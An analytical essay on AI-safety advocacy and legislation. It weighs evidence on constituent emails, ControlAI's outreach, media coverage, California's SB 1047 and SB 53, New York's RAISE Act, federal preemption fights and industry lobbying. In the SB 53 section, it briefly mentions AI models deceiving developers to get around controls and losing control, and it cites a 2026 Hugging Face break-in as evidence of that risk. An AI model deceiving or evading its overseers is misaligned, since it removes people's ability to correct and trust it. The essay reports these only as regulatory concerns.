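Advocacy groups usually advise supporters to write in their own words. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a study in which 88% of congressional staffers said personalised emails influence the lawmakers they work for, though only 19% of those said the emails had a lot of influence. Staffers are unlikely to admit to ignoring voters, so the true figures may be lower.

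The argument for personal messages is that the effort they take shows the sender cares. A letter can take an evening to write, while signing a form email takes about two minutes, and software can send a thousand more with almost no extra work. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper argues that legislators now care more about whether they trust the source.

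Form emails also contain little that officials don't already know. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* examined messages that the campaign group MoveOn generated about a US rule on mercury pollution. Even among the 1,000 longest emails that senders had altered, very few contained potentially relevant new information.

The experiments don't fit this advice well. Bergan's New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form letters, and the Michigan callers were repeating a request they had just heard, yet both campaigns influenced votes. One explanation is that legislators have since grown used to mass messages. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* suggests that online testimony, which takes little effort, doesn't have much impact on New Hampshire's representatives.

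None of these experiments compared personal messages with form emails. A personal message is still the safer choice for someone with time to write one, but a form email is better than nothing. In a later article, Bergan warns that lawmakers may discount messages they disagree with, and suggests citing good evidence.

A campaign also has to get people to write to lawmakers, and frightening them may not help. 50CAN describes two experiments by Levine and Kline on 101,451 people, in which some emails about climate change included an extra paragraph on the threat to readers' food or health. These paragraphs made readers' opinions greener but reduced petition signatures by 15% and 13% respectively. The researchers think fear made people less willing to give time and money. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of acting on climate change increased signatures.

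ControlAI warns of extinction, which is about as frightening as a message can get, so it could convince many people who then do nothing. The group could easily test two emails against each other, one about what a ban would protect and one about what superintelligence might destroy.

### What ControlAI's messages achieved

In its 2025 report, ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers from over 30,000 people, or about five each. The number of people is a better measure of public concern than the number of messages, because an American can easily write to two senators and a representative at once.

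ControlAI's page about its US work now lists more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. If all 195,000 had gone to the 535 members of Congress within a single year, each would have received about seven a week, a small fraction of the contacts a member usually gets. *Writing your representatives* reports that members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may receive 3,000 now.

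The same post estimates that 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. On that basis, 195,000 would have about a 10% chance. But the estimate scales up results from New Hampshire and Michigan to a much busier legislature, and it assumes that a vote takes place, which may never happen for a bill to ban superintelligence.

The British figures include an estimate of results, so they can be compared with the experiments. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes about five to ten signatures to over 10,000 emails from UK subscribers, or about 0.5 to 1 signature per thousand emails. The table assumes that all of these emails went to the 650 MPs.

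| Campaign | Messages per lawmaker | Gain in support | Extra supporters per thousand messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | about 3 | 20 points | about 67 |
| Michigan phone calls | 22 to 65 | 12 points | about 2 to 5 |
| ControlAI's UK emails | about 15 | about 1 point | 0.5 to 1 |

ControlAI's emails did much worse than the messages in the experiments, which isn't surprising because an MP can ignore a request for a signature indefinitely, while the American legislators had a vote coming up. An MP also has far more constituents than a New Hampshire legislator, so 15 emails are easier to overlook.

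The estimate of five to ten signatures is very uncertain because there was no control group. Some of those MPs might have signed without any emails. But the estimate could also be too low, because an MP who ignored three emails but later accepted a meeting and signed would probably be counted as a success for the meeting. If García Martínez is right that emails made MPs more willing to engage, the direct count misses much of the emails' value.

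ControlAI could test whether voters' messages move MPs by copying Bergan's method. It could ask its roughly 50,000 British subscribers to write to their MPs only if they live in a randomly chosen half of constituencies, then compare how many MPs sign up in each half.

Even at the estimated rate, the emails look worthwhile. A thousand of them yield about as many signatures as one or two briefings, and they take supporters roughly 33 hours in total and staff hardly any time. The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, was much larger, with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, or some 300 per MP.

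### Getting into the news

The effect of news coverage is hard to measure because editors choose stories that already interest people. King, Schneer and White avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) by persuading 48 mostly small US news outlets to take part in their research.

For each experiment, the researchers picked a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar and randomly picked one for publication. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

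About three extra articles led to an average of 13,166 extra posts. The reported 62.7% increase is the week's extra posts as a share of an average day's total. Compared with the whole week's total, the increase was 10.4%. The effect had almost disappeared by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 points toward the opinion expressed in the articles.

This is a large effect for a few small outlets, and it suggests that campaigners should try to get several outlets to cover a subject in the same week. ControlAI's report lists 18 media pieces that resulted from its work over 14 months, little more than one a month. Unless several came out together, they probably had less effect on public discussion than they could have.

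King, Schneer and White measured what the public said, which may not influence lawmakers. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million tweets about AI from the public with those from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Members of Congress tended to talk more about AI after the public did, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic effects, not its ethics.

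Schiff's data can't prove that the public caused the change, since both groups may have been reacting to the same news at different speeds. They also predate ChatGPT. Still, the result gives campaigners reason to doubt that more public discussion of extinction will automatically reach Congress, and stories about AI and jobs may be more likely to do so.

### Paying video makers to warn about AI

ControlAI also works with online video creators. Its 2025 report counts 14 videos with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. These collaborations can reach far more people than ControlAI's own videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos ControlAI posted on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. A single paid collaboration received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI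 sponsored received 1.8 million.

Critics say money like this creates the appearance of a popular movement. In Fortune (2025), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls AI-risk campaigning "top down" rather than grassroots, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also criticizes its wealthy donors. The blogger Matthew Adelstein replies that a danger doesn't become less serious because some rich people are worried about it.

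Adelstein is right about the danger, but the critics have a point about the movement. A million views of a sponsored video show that a campaign could pay a popular creator, but are little evidence of how many people were already worried. A lawmaker would learn more from what viewers did next. Even if all 30,000 people who used ControlAI's message tools had come from the two sponsored videos, they would equal less than 1% of the views.

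Sponsorship can also tie a warning to one group's reputation. One commenter on *RA x ControlAI video*, a discussion of an animated film made with the YouTube channel Rational Animations, liked the film but wished it had ended with general advice instead of an appeal to join ControlAI. General advice would stay relevant longer, but a viewer who has just learned about the risk may need a specific next step, as a briefed lawmaker does.

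The warning that reached the public most dramatically in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, and nobody sponsored it. He gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September, so nobody could accuse him of warning people for money. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers. Other people on social media told readers to call their legislators, according to Fortune (2026).

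### Salience or argument?

More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll at the November US midterms said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Wiblin ranks AI lower among the reasons for the Democrats' victory, but the two findings are compatible because several issues can weigh heavily on the same voter.

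The poll is weak evidence of support for ControlAI's position, though. It put AI and data centres together, so it doesn't separate people who fear losing control of AI from people who object to a data centre near their home. Some of these voters want a moratorium on data centres, which ControlAI refuses to back.

After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But some incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

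Most members acted only after the hacking incidents, though the advocates' case had hardly changed since 2023. The timing seems to owe more to the attention the incidents drew than to the advocates' arguments. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. Unlike a general warning about superintelligence, an incident gives a lawmaker a company to question and a deadline to set.

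The experiments also suggest that lawmakers pay close attention to signs of what voters want. Michigan's callers only gave their names and asked for a yes vote, but they had a clear effect, unlike the veteran who explained his bills face to face in Camp and colleagues' study.

But argument and salience are hard to separate. The Hugging Face attack was both news and evidence that AI companies could lose control of their systems, so a lawmaker who became more worried afterwards may have been reasoning soundly. Arguments also matter more when lawmakers consider details, as with the drafting error in Zelizer's experiment.

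A member of Congress who hears from voters worried about AI could respond by supporting a ban on superintelligence or rules on chatbots for children. A briefing or a draft bill can influence that choice.

Because AI is so prominent, ControlAI's form emails might be most useful on decisions few voters follow, such as whether a committee keeps a particular clause in a bill.

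## Which coalitions have won laws, and how?

A briefing may persuade one lawmaker, but passing a law takes a majority and, in the United States, usually the signature of a governor or the president. Groups that fear a catastrophe from AI are too small to win that support alone, so they look for allies, many of whom distrust the AI industry for different reasons.

Allies can offer a lawmaker things that a briefing can't. A trade union has members in most districts, and calls from constituents moved votes in the Michigan experiment. An evangelical association gives a Republican political cover that a research institute in Berkeley can't. Some lawmakers also depend on a union or business group at elections, and may follow its advice on a subject they know little about.

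The drawback of a coalition is that its members have to agree on what to ask for. If they ask only for what all of them want, the demand gets narrower. If they word it vaguely, a lawmaker can agree without doing anything specific. If they put everyone's requests into one bill, opponents have more to attack.

Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because the allies need to agree only that it is bad. After one such victory, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Kak added that deciding what they did want was harder, in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

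### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or helped write it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared widely.

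The last of these was mainly interested in CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that academics could use without investors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, says that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the two wish lists. Wiener had become interested in the subject partly by attending San Francisco gatherings where researchers and activists discussed the future of AI.

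The bill's safety rules covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers would have needed strong cybersecurity and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model, and would have had to check whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have kept the rules up to date.

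The coalition grew well beyond the bill's sponsors. The Verge named the Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Latino Community Foundation and Elon Musk among its powerful supporters. Most of the AI industry, former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it.

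Legislators passed the bill anyway, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten. In a poll with neutral wording agreed by both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely holds this view and blames wealthy donors who opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same argument in a 2025 letter and said it had also been their position on SB 1047. But they didn't want the large models regulated either, so Astral Codex Ten is probably right to doubt their sincerity.

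Some of the actors who supported SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The technology policy writer Dean Ball warned that AI safety would become one more anti-technology cause on the left if its advocates kept recruiting such people. He advised splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and trying to pass any one of them.

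### SB 53, the bill that he signed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did roughly what Ball had suggested. At first it only protected whistleblowers in AI companies and planned for CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* recorded no timely opposition to the bill, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025.

A group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 recommended in June that AI developers be more transparent. On 9 July, Encode AI (2025) announced that Wiener was adding the group's recommendations to the bill. This change ended the consensus, but the bill still passed the Assembly by 45 to 7 (California Legislature, *SB 53*) and its final Senate vote by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

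The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't let the state stop a release.

The coalition behind SB 53 looked much like the one behind SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor. The Assembly committee's list of registered supporters has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode. The supporters include unions, parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction, and the University of California.

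Anthropic was probably the most useful new ally. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* calls it the first large AI company to back SB 53. It had come round to SB 1047 late and after asking for changes, and in its letter on SB 53 it still criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Opponents had softened too. The Chamber of Commerce had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but it would drop its opposition to SB 53 if Wiener amended the bill further, and it thanked him for the amendments so far.

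The vote totals suggest that the wider coalition didn't make the difference. SB 53 got about as many votes in its final Senate vote as SB 1047 had, and slightly fewer in the Assembly. Legislators had already been willing to pass a strong bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, which followed his own experts' advice and required much less of the companies.

Wiener and the sponsors gave up a lot to get SB 53 passed. The bill never had SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. During 2025 it also lost its requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its whistleblower protection for contractors. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the largest possible fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

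The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developers to get around controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. So the law may not have required OpenAI to report the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even though safety advocates would want a government to receive that kind of warning.

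CalCompute, by contrast, remained almost unchanged in both bills, which makes sense because the companies had no strong reason to fight a public computing cluster. As a result, the safety groups made most of the concessions.

Without safety groups, California would very likely have no law on catastrophic AI risk. They were among the sponsors of both Wiener bills, and the failed one, SB 1047, may have made the later one possible, because Newsom might never have appointed his experts if it hadn't reached his desk. Legislators were already willing to regulate AI, since Newsom signed several other AI bills around the time of the 2024 veto, including one on deepfakes.

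It is less clear how much SB 53 changed what companies do. Anthropic's letter supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and its main competitors already followed. The law helps by making it harder for a company to drop those practices when a competitor gets ahead, but it doesn't require anything the more careful companies weren't already doing.

### What New York cut from the RAISE Act

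New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stronger than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Two Democrats, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, sponsored it. The Software and Information Industry Association urged lawmakers to withdraw it, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*.

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor can ask for "chapter amendments", which means signing the original bill in return for a promise that legislators will pass another one changing it. The promise isn't legally binding, but no legislature has broken one, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul has asked for changes to about one bill in seven.

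Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act amounted to a new bill. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her opening offer copied California's SB 53 nearly word for word. She signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amended it. In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects.

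The biggest loss was the rule that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. The amended act requires only a warning in the company's safety plan. The original also covered any developer spending more than $100 million a year on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The final version uses revenue instead, so the main duties could miss a start-up with billions from investors but few customers, as well as some Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. Maximum fines fell by 90%, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

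| | Which developers it covers | Does it forbid unsafe releases? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Those training models with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Yes | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53, in force | Main duties: those using over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with revenue above $500 million | No | $1 million |
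| RAISE Act, as passed | Those spending over $100 million a year on computing | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Main duties depend on revenue, as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislators did win some things back. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, not 15 days, even if they only reasonably believe that one has happened. Their safety plans must explain in detail how they handle each risk, whereas California requires them to explain how they "approach" it. A new state office will oversee AI developers. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". He lost a Democratic primary the following June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

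But SB 53 clearly weakened New York's law. Hochul's first offer was the text that California's advocates had accepted as the best they could get, and the local trade group Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for matching it. A coalition that accepts a weak law in one state should expect opponents to propose the same law in the next.

A weak law can still be a useful starting point. A draft federal bill of June 2026 defined catastrophe as SB 53 does, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and used the same $500 million revenue threshold. It added independent audits every six months, which California had dropped.

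Safety advocates' contribution is harder to judge in New York than in California. City & State New York credits legislative leaders with the late improvements, and Gounardes and Bores were determined sponsors who might have written a similar bill without the advocates. The public record supports, at most, the conclusion that New York's law would have been a copy of California's if nobody in the legislature had held out for more.

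### How states, churches and Steve Bannon beat a federal ban on state AI laws

All of these state laws would have had almost no effect if Congress had passed the moratorium it considered in the summer of 2025. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into President Trump's budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep it there.

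Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but every provision has to concern spending or revenue. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal broadband money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband fund, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI. This gave rural senators who had no opinion about AI a reason to worry about the ban.

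Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among opponents of the moratorium on state AI enforcement. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it.

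Many of the Republicans among them were protecting laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban would undo a new Texas law to protect children. The Texas legislature wouldn't meet again for two years, so it couldn't quickly pass a replacement. Bereaved parents also took part, including Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. She wrote that the ban would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

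Hardly anyone mentioned catastrophe. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published a web page called *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. On it, Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, based its argument on deepfake pornography and fraud.

This is very different from García Martínez's rule of giving everyone the same message. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post about the vote, defends the difference by arguing that people who want to pass a good law should say why they really want it, but people who want to stop a bad one can fairly point out everything wrong with it. That seems reasonable as long as the advocates believe each argument. The drawback is that a senator who voted against the ban because of deepfakes learned nothing about superintelligence.

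### The last two days

The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and an early critic of the ban. On Sunday 29 June 2025 she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices, a major concern in Nashville.

That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the compromise might not protect those laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day. By then Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, had persuaded Steve Bannon to spend an hour of his talk show, *War Room*, on the subject. Davis told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 viewers contacted their senators 9,000 times. That averages 90 contacts per senator on the day of the vote.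 Davis also urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet, and Trump never endorsed the compromise in public.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening. She and two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, brought the Senate to a 50–50 split, and Susan Collins then joined them. At about four the next morning, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The 99 votes overstate how strong the opposition was. Neil Chilson, who supported the ban, said Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote so that nobody would look defeated. He called it a "really close win" for the opponents, and the real margin was probably a vote or two.

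Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staffers told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis did it, and a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute agreed, though a lobbyist there might have been expected to credit the safety groups. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. According to Transformer, she might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI.

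They could all be right, because when a bill fails by one or two votes, several groups may each have been necessary to defeat it. LawAI's analysis is safety advocates' clearest contribution, because it gave Blackburn a specific reason to think the deal wouldn't deliver what she wanted. But Senator Maria Cantwell made a similar objection, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, so Blackburn might have heard it anyway.

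Blackburn was willing to accept a ban when she thought it exempted child safety and artists, and changed her mind only when she learned that it didn't. Transformer therefore thinks a ban that applied only to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

### Preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, through the annual defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in protest, along with unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*. On 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* explains that the coalition held because its members still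 only had to oppose a blanket ban with no real federal rules to replace the state ones.

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the leftover broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of losing funds. By May 2026 the task force existed, but several other parts of the order had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

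The threat of lawsuits may still have worked in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The suits may not have been the only reason, but they show a limit of this coalition, because the phone calls it used to pressure senators don't influence a lawsuit.

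In Congress, supporters of preemption seem to have learned from their defeats. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that in March 2026 they planned to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills. This would have made preemption awkward for child-safety groups to oppose.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a more careful trade. Their draft would have let states keep regulating how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced federal audits and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

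This was almost the split Transformer had warned of. Parents, artists and consumer groups cared mainly about how people use AI, so the draft would have left most of what they had fought for intact. Only the safety groups cared much about laws on how companies build it, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the draft also offered the safety groups something no state had given them.

The November midterms then changed the bargaining. With Democrats about to take over both chambers, Trahan said on 19 November that the bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act, should override only weaker state laws. Privacy advocates call this a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. It largely would, at least where state laws are stronger than the federal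 one.

State lawmakers may not defend these laws as hard as they defended their own in 2025. At a panel on 1 December, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia opposed a three-year freeze but said Congress should deal with catastrophic risks and states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would be a natural ally for safety groups in Utah, but they couldn't count on him to oppose a federal law that took over frontier safety and left the rest to the states.

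### From Bannon to Rice, with no bill attached

The widest coalition has made the most far-reaching demand, though its members needed to agree on less than those of any other. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Miotti notes that the signatories include Bannon, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Nobel laureates and faith leaders also signed.

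Wiener's coalition couldn't have been as broad as the letter's. His sponsors had to decide which companies a law should cover, how large the fines should be and who would enforce it, and each decision created opponents. The letter leaves all of this open, along with what countries should do if one of them refuses to stop.

Even people who cite the letter approvingly have different plans. The Labour peer Lord Hunt compares the agreement he wants to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has ratified. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries that would use its control over chips to stop everyone else, and says this "does not mean a global regulator". A nationalist like Bannon would presumably find Miotti's version easier to accept than Hunt's. A bill or a treaty would force the letter's signatories to choose between such plans.

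The letter is still useful in a briefing because an advocate can show Bannon's name to a Republican staffer and Rice's to a Democratic one, which makes the subject look less like the other party's cause. The letter also suggests that Ball was wrong to expect AI safety to become a left-wing cause.

Some of the conservative support may also rest on more than a shared dislike of technology companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for caution, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose superintelligence itself, so exempting child-safety laws from a ban wouldn't satisfy them.

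On the Monday when Bannon's viewers contacted their senators 9,000 times, they knew which vote was coming and what to ask for. By contrast, his signature on the letter put no pressure on any particular lawmaker, and it didn't commit him to support a bill from someone like Bernie Sanders. ControlAI and its allies could test the coalition's strength by asking each signatory to endorse a specific text, or just to call one senator about it.

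## How far do industry access and money offset it?

AI companies lobby too, and they often meet people with more power than a backbench MP. While about three ControlAI employees were lobbying Parliament, British ministers were meeting the industry several times a week.

### Who gets to see a minister

British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. In the lists for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI that they attributed to the AI industry and its supporters. The technology department, DSIT, held 314 of these, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at DSIT, while everyone outside the industry combined had 28. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister, which wasn't at DSIT.

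If there were 28 meetings with outsiders and 8.7 times as many with industry, the total would be about 272, not 314. The other 42 may have been with regulators, or a "voice" may not be the same thing as a meeting.

DSIT's own registers suggest that the total is about right but the ratio may be too high. DSIT (2025) has about 35 entries for July to September 2025 that give AI as a purpose of the meeting, and DSIT (2026) has about 75 for the following quarter. That averages 55 a quarter, a little below the 63 that a total of 314 implies. Between 13 and 19 of the 75 were with universities, unions, non-profits, public bodies or individual academics, depending on how one classifies people like Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs an AI company. So in that quarter industry had three to five times as many entries as everyone else. Earlier quarters may have been more one-sided.

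The way DSIT records meetings also affects the ratio. On 26 November 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, discussed the Budget with businesses, and the register has ten entries for that discussion, two of them for the same company. In July, a minister discussed public attitudes to AI with 21 organisations, including Citizens Advice and the Trades Union Congress, and the register has one entry for all of them. Counting entries therefore gives the businesses ten times as much weight as the 21 organisations.

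Most of the industry's meetings don't seem to have been about blocking laws. Of the 75 entries for late 2025, 15 mention AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, and only one, OpenAI's, mentions AI regulation. Three mention AI safety, up from none in the previous quarter. Still, a minister who hears mostly about investment may come to think of AI mainly as a source of growth, even if nobody in those meetings argues against regulation.

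ControlAI appears in neither register, but at least one group that warns of extinction from AI is listed. The Center for AI Safety met the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan on 7 October 2025.

These lists omit much lobbying, including informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers. MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody can compare ControlAI's 160 or so parliamentary meetings with the industry's. According to lgonza and the co-author, twelve AI organisations hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used three each. People also move between government and industry. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee objected when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role. Narayan had met Clifford in September 2025 to discuss the country's AI priorities.

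Other counts also show that large technology companies have easy access to ministers. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in Labour's first six months in office. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back* reports 161 meetings with the technology industry over the same period, including those with senior civil servants. Kyle, then technology secretary, defended the meetings by saying, "That's how you deliver value for the public." Ministers need to talk to companies that build data centres and supply public services, but a company with business in Whitehall every month can also use those conversations to raise concerns about a bill, without requesting a separate meeting as a campaign group must.

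### What the companies spend in Washington

US companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

The $7.5 million total may be too high. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies' own filings list $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method. That would make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but it doesn't explain why the total is higher than the sum of the three, so $5.79 million is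 the safer number.

Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the quarter before, Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $5.3 million and paid for 111 lobbyists, according to Issue One. By comparison, ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people briefing Congress. But Alphabet's lobbyists also work on tax, privacy and competition, so only some of them would spend much time on AI.

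A better measure is how much Washington's lobbyists earn from AI work. Bloomberg Government estimates almost $130 million for 2025, over six times the $20 million a year that the former Center for AI Policy employee estimated for direct advocacy on AI safety, though both numbers are rough.

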